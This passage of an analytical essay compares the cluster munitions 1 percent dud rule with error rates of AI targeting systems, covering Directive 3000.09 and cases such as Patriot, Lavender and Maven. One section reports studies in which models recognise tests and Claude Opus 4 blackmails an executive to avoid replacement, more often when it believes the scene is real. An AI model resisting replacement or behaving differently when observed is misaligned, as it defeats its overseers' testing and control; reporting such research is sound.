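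Munitions made in or after 1980 had to belong to one of the types listed in a technical annex. A state that could not comply at once could keep and use other types for eight years, and could then extend this by up to four more. An army could therefore have fired bomblets with no safeguard for twelve years after the protocol took effect.

The 1 percent clause permitted a cluster munition whose mechanism or design left "no more than 1% unexploded ordnance across the range of intended operational environments". The wording closely follows the US export law, but it covers duds "after dispersal" instead of the ambiguous "after arming", so bomblets that never armed would have counted. Most of the duds in Norway's 2006 trial had never armed, so the M85 could have passed under the export law's wording but would have failed under the protocol's. Bomblets in a shell that never opened would still not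 have counted.

The 1 percent clause was only one way to qualify. The annex also permitted any type whose bomblets had at least one other safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, a self-neutralization mechanism or a battery that runs down. The safeguard had to "effectively ensure" that unexploded bomblets would no longer function, but the annex gave no figure or test for this. A government with M85s could have cited their self-destruct mechanism and kept them indefinitely, despite the results in Lebanon. The 1 percent clause mattered mainly for weapons that had none of the other listed safeguards, or for owners who wanted to avoid the protocol's other rules.

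The United States sided with those owners. In September 2010, at its request, the drafters moved the clause to a different annex, which listed weapons that the protocol would not cover at all. The chair moved it back in November 2011. In *Statement on Chair's First Revised Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions*, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, speaking for the campaigners, saw no real effect on use, because armies could use the weapons without limit under either annex. But the move added an obligation for any state relying on the 1 percent clause to explain in its annual report how it had determined that its weapons complied.

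This reporting rule appears in the November 23 version of the CCW Fourth Review Conference's *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011). It requires a report of "the methodology used" but not of the results. It sets no sample size or confidence level and gives nobody the power to reject a method. Norway could have complied by reporting that it had fired M85s at flat gravel with the lower propellant charge, conditions that kept the failure rate under 1 percent. Such a report would still have been useful, because readers could have seen that the test left out the higher charge.

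Goose described the permitted failure rate as "claimed (not confirmed)" and called the clause unverifiable. *Cluster Munition Coalition Analysis of CCW Draft Protocol VI on Cluster Munitions* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2011) accepts that the reporting rule made the text stronger, but objects that failure rates are always much lower in tests than in combat. The evidence covers too few types of bomblet to support "always", but the objection is sound because the draft made no one responsible for comparing a state's test results with how its weapons performed in war.

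### Whether a weak rule was better than none

Phillip Spector, the head of the US delegation, argued that the protocol offered the only chance of binding the main users and producers. These countries held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stockpiles, according to the speech quoted in Global Issues' *U.S. Leads Challenge to Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2011). The United States said the protocol would affect more weapons in the US stockpile alone than the convention did in all its member states combined. Ukraine expected to lose more than 60 percent of its 700,000 tons of cluster munitions.

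Ecuador replied that many of these weapons were obsolete and already due for disposal. Grip similarly finds that the draft repeated American law in important respects and would have added few new duties for the United States. That was right in 2011, when the Pentagon's own 2018 deadline was set to arrive years before the protocol's longest deferral could have run out.

Later events make the American case look stronger. Patrick Shanahan canceled the Pentagon's deadline with a memo in 2017, but he could not have canceled a treaty that way. The draft protocol also banned transfers of any munition outside the permitted types, and its deferral period did not apply to transfers. The artillery shells that President Biden sent to Ukraine from 2023 contained bomblets that had no self-destruct mechanism and exceeded the 1 percent limit even by the Pentagon's own figure. If the United States had ratified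 the protocol, sending them would have violated it. Biden might have sent them anyway, since he found a way around the export law, but the legal and diplomatic consequences would have been more serious.

Opponents feared that the draft protocol would make cluster munitions respectable again. The French envoy, Eric Danon, compared it to a limit on gas emissions, which does not make pollution below the limit legitimate.

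The comparison works for states outside the convention, where no specific rule limited the weapon in the first place, but less well for the convention's members. France itself said that the ban's political force lay in stigma, and stigma depends on people believing that no version of the weapon is acceptable.

The CCW set failure limits for scattered mines in 1996, and the treaty banning anti-personnel mines still gained more than 150 members, so a numeric rule and a ban can exist together. But the landmine limits came before the ban, which went further, whereas the cluster munitions ban was already in place when states negotiated the 1% threshold, and its members saw the threshold as a retreat. This difference in order probably explains much of why states accepted a numeric limit for landmines and refused one for cluster munitions.

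*Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, argues that some governments were also motivated by resentment of the Oslo process for bypassing the CCW, and that the talks were partly a contest over who makes international rules. Israel's closing speech fits this description, since Israel rejected the convention as a standard for anyone outside it.

### The last afternoon

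The negotiations ended on November 25, 2011. The CCW Fourth Review Conference's *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) shows that Spector offered late amendments to answer the complaint that the protocol would authorize the use of cluster munitions. He proposed deleting the word "use" from the main prohibitions. The protocol would then have limited what states could make, keep and transfer, and left the use of cluster munitions to the general law of war.

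France called deleting the 1 percent rule a very important concession. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states including itself, replied that the new text would not regulate any form of use. Both were right, because a rule that forbids firing bomblets with a failure rate above 1 percent seems to permit firing those below it, and deleting the rule removes both the limit and the apparent permission.

The president asked whether any party opposed adoption. Honduras expressed surprise at the question, since Costa Rica had just answered it, and the president dropped the protocol. Grip counts more than 50 CCW parties in opposition. The UN record lists 50 states in Costa Rica's group, but at least one of them, Nigeria, was only an observer. Switzerland said separately that it could not support the text. Poland complained that the 50 were not a majority, but the CCW's consensus rule allowed a minority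 to block the protocol.

### Lithuania's withdrawal and the newer munitions

On March 6, 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government cited the threat from Russia, which has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine. The government also repeated the argument made in 2007 that newer designs are better. A member can leave the convention on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it must wait until the war is over.

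Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland also gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five still belong to the CCW's landmine protocol, so any anti-personnel mines they scatter must meet its failure limits. No treaty sets such limits for Lithuania's cluster munitions, so it can buy bomblets with any failure rate, subject only to the general law of war and the seller's conditions.

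The 1 percent figure survives mainly as a rule that governments apply to themselves. South Korea, which has not joined the convention, buys only cluster munitions with self-destruct mechanisms and a failure rate of 1 percent or less, according to Grip. The Pentagon reportedly bought Israeli cluster munitions with a claimed failure rate below 1 percent. The rejected protocol would have required the United States to tell other governments how it had established such a claim if it relied on the 1 percent clause, but no treaty now requires this.

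The Army's planned XM1208 shell shows how differently the two kinds of rule treat a new design. It carries nine bomblets, few enough for the convention's exemption, but each must also weigh more than four kilograms. Nine that heavy would total over 36 kilograms, and a standard 155-millimeter shell weighs only about 45, which leaves little for the casing. The XM1208 therefore almost certainly fails the weight requirement, as anyone with its specifications can work out. Checking it against a 1 percent failure limit would require test data that only the Army and the manufacturer have.

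## What tests of AI targeting systems measure

A bomblet in a trial either explodes or doesn't, but software that looks for targets can fail in two ways. It can miss a target, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a person or object that isn't one. A test has to count both errors, because a system could avoid every false alarm by flagging nothing or find every target by flagging everything.

### Moving the cut-off

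Recognition software usually scores each object in view by how closely it resembles the targets in its training data, and flags every object that scores above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more targets, so a developer's report is incomplete unless it gives both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

Suppose a system observes 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets. It finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 people, so it flags 95 people correctly and 99 wrongly. The error rate is 1 percent among people who aren't targets but 51 percent among people it flags. Both figures are correct, so the manufacturer could quote the first and a critic the second from the same test.

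The next table shows the same system at other cut-offs, assuming that the scores of targets and of other people follow bell curves of equal width.

| Cut-off | Targets found, of 100 | Others flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 495 | 83% |
| As in the example | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| High | 81 | 10 | 11% |
| Very high | 60 | 1 | 2% |

An army that wanted no more than 1 percent of flags to be wrong would have to accept finding only about 54 of the 100 targets. If it insisted on finding 95 with the same 1 percent limit, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,300 of the other people. After the test, a unit that wants more targets can also lower the cut-off for flagging someone, so a failure-rate threshold would have to fix the cut-off too.

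The share of wrong flags also depends on how common targets are. If half of the 10,000 people were targets, the same system at the same cut-off would flag 4,750 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so 1 percent of its flags would be wrong. If just ten were targets, about 91 percent would be wrong. Tests that use equal numbers of tanks and civilian trucks are close to the first case, but targets may be as rare as in the second when a drone flies over a town.

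For video, the false-alarm rate can also be calculated per image or per person. If the system analyzes 20 images of each person, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 18 percent of non-targets at least once. Errors in neighboring frames are far from independent, so the true share would be lower, but a rate per image still can't be used as a rate per person.

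The example also assumes that someone knows which 100 people are lawful targets. Testers can label a picture "tank" or "truck" with some confidence, but they can't label a person "fighter" from a picture alone, because the right label can depend on what the person is doing or whether he is trying to surrender. Most recognition tests therefore measure whether software identifies a kind of object, which is only part of what the rule of distinction requires.

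### Published results

Academic tests of recognition from drones are public, but their scores are easy to misread. VisDrone is a set of images taken by drones over Chinese cities, in which software must find pedestrians, cars and other objects. *VisDrone-DET2021* (Cao and colleagues) reports that the three best entries in the 2021 contest each scored about 39.4 percent. The score, average precision, combines results across many cut-offs and penalizes software for drawing an imprecise box around an object, so it isn't the percentage of objects found. It is useful for ranking systems, but a commander would need the two error rates at the cut-off the weapon will use.

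US Army exercises have compared soldiers with Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell to about 30 percent in snow. The published figures include no false-alarm rates, so readers cannot work out from them how many of Maven's flags were wrong. They also leave out speed, the main reason armies want such software.

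Developers of an experimental Air Force target-recognition program trained it on images of a single missile seen from an oblique angle, then tested it on images from a different sensor that showed several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports that the software was right about 25 percent of the time, although its own confidence estimate was about 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. He gave no sample size, so the 25 percent is only a rough figure, but the gap is wide enough to show that an operator who relied on the software's confidence would have had no warning of its errors.

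Researchers have tested language models mostly on command decisions, where a failure rate is harder to define. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a fictional US-China crisis. The models agreed with the experts on much of the overall course of action, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of them. These results are worrying, but they aren't error rates, because a war game has no agreed right answer. They also don't measure how well a model identifies vehicles, since the models were playing leaders.

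In February 2026 the reliability of language models became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to allow its Claude models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for that purpose. In that statement he didn't give a failure rate that would be acceptable. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so no public record of performance could show whether the models are reliable enough.

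Most of the recognition results above are years old. Current systems may do much better, but outsiders can't check. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the department's review of autonomous weapons. The department was still sharing little information in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Other armies are no more open. Russia has used the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous and that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, but has published no failure rate for it.

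### How software differs from a fuze

Engineers could explain part of the gap between the M85's results in Norway and in Lebanon. They have fewer possible causes to check with a fuze than with recognition software, whose performance can fall because the scene looks different in ways nobody thought to record. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained software to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use, using images taken before 2013. On images from 2016 onward, it was right 53 percent of the time on average but 32 percent of the time in Africa, the region where it did worst, a difference that the average alone would not show.

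An enemy can also deliberately present a system with scenes unlike its training data. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defense analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a system for detecting people. Engineers spent six days training it on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. The test was small and informal, but it shows how quickly opponents can find behavior that the training data left out.

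Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white strips on a stop sign and made a road-sign classifier misread it in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. They had designed the strips to fool that particular classifier, which an enemy may not be able to obtain.

Some opponents may prefer to make a targeting system raise false alarms rather than miss targets. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to the defense secretary, warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing allied soldiers or local civilians to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights. A failure rate measured on ordinary scenes could be far lower than the rate under this kind of manipulation.

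Software errors also repeat in every drone running the same software, whereas a fault shared by the bomblets in one shell may be absent from the next. If the 99 wrong flags in the example came from a fault that makes a farmer carrying a long tool look like a rifleman, the same farmers would be at risk from every drone that passed, while random errors would put different people at risk each day. Different systems can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Adding a second system to check the first would therefore remove fewer errors than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

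A developer can replace a weapon's software overnight, whereas a stored bomblet changes only as it ages. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released three months apart under the same product name. The task, which was unrelated to weapons, was to distinguish prime numbers from other numbers. The first version was 84 percent accurate and the second 51 percent.

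Military developers also change their software quickly. DARPA's team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights of an AI-controlled fighter jet, the X-62A, in 2022 and 2023, so those flights can't count as 21 trials of one system.

Language models pose a problem that fuzes do not, because a model may recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge which records of conversations and tasks, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests. Given one record from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test record as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

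A model's ability to recognize a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control which belief the model formed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. There is no reason to expect simple image-recognition software to change its behavior in this way. The risk applies to weapons or targeting aids that use a general-purpose model, where it could make a good test result almost useless.

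### Simulation and logs

Developers can reply that software is far easier to test than ammunition. By the arithmetic used for bomblets, showing that the system in the example wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,300 people would take about 31,000 independent observations without a false alarm. Firing that many shells would be very expensive, but a computer can process that many images in hours. Testers can run the same images through each new version, so an update need not make their results out of date. They can also simulate snow, smoke or a new camouflage pattern, and nobody has to search a minefield afterward.

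Logs could solve the counting problem that King and colleagues faced in Lebanon. A weapon can record every object it observed, the score it gave each one and the software version it was running. An army that kept those records would know exactly how many flags the system raised.

This reply is strong for errors that come from chance but weaker for problems particular to software. Thirty-one thousand frames from ten flights provide far less information than 31,000 independent scenes, much as thousands of bomblets from a few shells provide less than the same number from many shells. A simulation also includes only the enemy tricks its designers thought of, and DARPA's designers had not anticipated the fir-tree disguise.

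Results from simulation can carry over reasonably well to real flight. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the X-62A program for DARPA, said in 2023 that the first flights had revealed some differences from simulation but no major problems. Flying an aircraft is a favorable case, however, because engineers have good models of the physics. They have no comparable model of how people in a town will dress, move and react under attack.

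Logs record what the system flagged but not whether it was right. If it flagged a car, for example, someone still has to establish who was inside. Missed targets are harder to identify, because a vehicle that the software ignored may leave no trace except in stored video that an analyst would have to search. Simulation and logging can make it easy to generate and count trials, which form the denominator of a failure rate, but confirming each error may still require an investigation on the ground.

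### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had a written policy on testing autonomous weapons since 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance, so it doesn't overlap with the rules on duds.

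The directive defines failure much more broadly than a dud rate does. Its list of causes includes human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under this definition, an anti-radiation missile that hit a civilian transmitter because someone fired it into the wrong area could count as a failure, even if the missile worked as designed.

But the failures that matter most under the directive are "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, as well as unacceptable collateral damage. An operator who approves one of the 99 wrong flags, believing the person is a fighter, does intend to attack that person, so it isn't clear that the Pentagon would have to count the mistake. A threshold built on this definition would also need to count intended attacks on people who were not lawful targets.

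The directive accepts a trade-off between false alarms and missed targets. Developers must reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the glossary adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive gives no number for "acceptable", but it assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the Pentagon has at least planned to develop such limits. The under secretary must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For AI, the directive calls for such requirements only to carry out the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability.

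Its testing rules address several ways software differs from a fuze. Tests must be realistic, include adversaries who adapt, and look for unexpected behavior. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. After the first operational tests, any change needs further testing, and the service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more testing. None of these rules specifically addresses a model that detects when it is being tested, and none sets a sample size, a confidence level or a maximum rate of false alarms.

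The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. They must verify that testing was adequate for "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". It makes sense to require more evidence for a weapon that could kill a crowd than for one that could sink an empty boat, but the officials decide how much more and don't publish the answer. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review, and the directive also leaves the meaning of "substantial" to judgment.

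Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects, and systems that use nonlethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, though the waiver doesn't cover the separate testing rules. The officials who may request a waiver are the same ones who conduct the reviews. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA.

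The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons relies heavily on the operator. If the operator in the worked example rejected 80 percent of the wrong flags and approved 95 percent of the right ones, the software and the operator together would select about 90 targets and 20 other people. This means 18 percent of the approved attacks would be on the wrong person. The directive requires training and a clear display for operators but sets no limit on this combined error rate.

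The boundary between the two classes of weapon can also shift during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks. Such a search could greatly raise the failure rate. Nearly every vehicle in the original formation was a target, so few flags could be wrong, but among civilian traffic the same software at the same cut-off could produce mostly false alarms.

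The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that proposes targets to a headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring many AI targeting aids under the testing rules, which seems right because a wrongly proposed target can be as deadly as a missile malfunction.

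### The 2026 revision

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to finish it and required a review every year after that. It also ordered standardized methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, but let officials classify those methods. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance under varied conditions, including those outside the intended ones, but it sets no level for either.

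Yearly review would suit software that changes quickly, but the order is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire if the revision compressed testing, and the question also covered errors in AI targeting recommendations. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the existing directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does lack detailed procedures, but it requires rigorous testing of any AI in a weapon.

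The update was due by September 3 and was still pending in late July. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore still the latest public guide to the department's requirements, and it has no numeric threshold. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States, Britain, Germany and dozens of other states have endorsed, also calls for rigorous testing without giving a failure rate. Classified requirements for particular weapons may include limits.

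Congress may put the review process into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would do so and add testing criteria, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

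The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against adaptive enemies and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", which again sets no permitted failure rate. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon could calculate failure rates from this repository if it also recorded how often each system was used and which software version it was running.

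## Error rates reported from wars

Congress may require the Pentagon to keep a repository of autonomous weapons' failures. For now, the public learns of errors in combat from occasional inquiries and from people who talk to journalists. These sources provide error rates, or some of the numbers needed to calculate them, for an American air defense system in 2003, an Israeli targeting system in Gaza, American targeting software in Iran and drones in Ukraine.

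### Two shootdowns and four rates

Patriot is an American air defense system whose radar and software classify objects in the sky and can attack them largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it protected, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriot batteries also fired on two allied aircraft, one British and one American, and killed three crew members.

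The board reported enough figures to calculate several error rates from these two shootdowns:

| Errors divided by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition aircraft sorties | 2 / 41,000 | 0.005%, or one in 20,500 |
| Patriot engagements | 2 / 11 | 18% |
| Days of war | 2 / 30 | One every 15 days |
| Days in use, summed over 60 fire units | 2 / 1,800 | One in 900 |

Patriot's error rate was about 0.005 percent per sortie and 18 percent per engagement, so it would have met a 1 percent limit on sorties but not one on engagements. A pilot would care most about the rate per sortie, while an officer deciding whether to trust the system's next warning would care about the rate per engagement.

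The rate per engagement also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the protected areas instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have dropped to about 2 percent. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, keeping wrong engagements to 1 percent would have required Patriot to shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties. Showing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.35 million sorties without a shootdown, about 33 times as many as the coalition flew.

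Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700.

In a third incident, reported in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriot didn't fire, so a count of misidentified aircraft would include this incident, but a count of wrongful attacks by Patriot would not.

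### Software, identification signal and operator

Three things went wrong before Patriot shot down the British Tornado, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study of accidents in complex systems. The software mistook the plane for an anti-radiation missile. An electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have prevented the attack, but it failed. The battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement, and the operator accepted the software's misidentification.

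An engineer could record this shootdown as a classification error, a communications failure or an operator error. If a different office tracked each type of failure, the shootdown could be counted three times, or not at all if each office blamed another. Even with access to classified briefings, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the three incidents.

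The operator's approval was a weak safeguard because the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, which would leave no time to deliberate, but it was poorly suited to Iraq, where crews faced few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* concludes from such accidents that designers often can't accurately predict the accident rate of a complex system whose parts react quickly to one another, because small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The Patriot case supports this only in part. The identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Planners who combined that record with the expected number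 of flights could have foreseen that shootdowns were likely, even if they couldn't have calculated a precise rate.

### Lavender's 10 percent

The best-known error rate for an AI targeting aid comes from unnamed Israeli officers. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a system that reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six intelligence officers told him that at its peak the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

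About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that Lavender had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then authorized its sweeping use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

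If this account is right, an army has already used a measured error rate to decide whether to rely on AI in lethal attacks. It is unclear whether the army set 10 percent as a limit beforehand or found the result good enough afterward. The figure is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, and it doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed.

Random sampling was a sound method, and a few hundred cases are enough for a rough estimate. If 30 people in a sample of 300 were wrongly identified, that would be consistent with a true error rate of about 7 to 14 percent. The bigger problem is that the staff were checking affiliation, which is a looser test than whether someone was a fighter whom the law of war allowed them to attack. They also presumably relied on the army's own intelligence, so errors in those files could have led them to count a wrong identification as correct.

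The 10 percent figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. An officer told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. A looser definition would have added people with weaker links to the group and probably produced more errors.

Errors could also occur between identifying a person and bombing a house. Officers said that people sometimes passed their phones to relatives or others, and that a target could leave home before the bomb fell. Suppose the system named the right person 90 percent of the time, and the army located that person correctly in 90 percent of attacks. If the two errors were independent, 19 percent of attacks would involve at least one. The army could have checked for such errors after each strike, but the officers said it had stopped doing damage assessments for junior militants to save time.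 The 10 percent error rate reported from the war therefore comes from a check made before attacks.

The Israeli army denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It has described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must independently examine whether a target is lawful. On that description, a wrong entry would become a targeting error only if an analyst accepted it. The officers' account of 20-second reviews suggests that analysts accepted nearly every entry, but the army has not published the review times or rejection rates needed to check this.

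### Civilian deaths accepted per strike

Two of Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. They said it allowed more than 100 for some senior commanders. The army says it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually and doesn't approve such harm by category.

These figures measure something different from the 10 percent error rate, although people sometimes quote them together as though they were the same. The error rate is how often the army chose the wrong person. The reported limits are how many other people it was willing to kill to reach its target, so they would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

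If 100 strikes on homes each killed 15 bystanders, and 10 of the 100 targets were wrongly identified, the strikes would kill 1,500 bystanders and 10 misidentified people. Removing nine of the wrong names from the list would spare those nine people and 135 bystanders. Lowering the limit on bystander deaths per strike from 15 to five, with the same list, would spare 1,000 bystanders. A failure-rate threshold for the software would leave that limit entirely to commanders.

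### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack, according to a Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

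On the first day of the Iran war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times, citing an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, reported that the school had once been inside the base's compound but that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

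Most accounts blame old information, but they differ on why nobody corrected it:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others missed the note and that military computer systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- The Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
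- Reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, whose sources blamed people.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe American forces had acted recklessly and carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The other accounts don't mention a commander. If Ynet's account is right, someone may have made a mistake about a person as well as a building. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, written for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, that the mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base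 had hit the school by accident.

The role of AI is still unclear. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators also examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so outsiders can't check Palantir's statement.

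Accounts of how the military used Anthropic's Claude with Maven also conflict. The Decoder reported that Claude, embedded in Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab.

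### How to count one school

The attack on the school was clearly a failure, but whether it counts as an AI failure depends on which account is right. If Maven proposed the school as a target, a count of wrong proposals should include it. If an old database listed the building as military and Maven only displayed the entry, the software may have worked as designed. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the platform worked as it should have and people overrode it.

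Human approval further complicates the count. According to the UN mission, American forces intended to hit this building, so the attack may not count as an "unintended engagement" under the Pentagon's directive, even if they misidentified the building.

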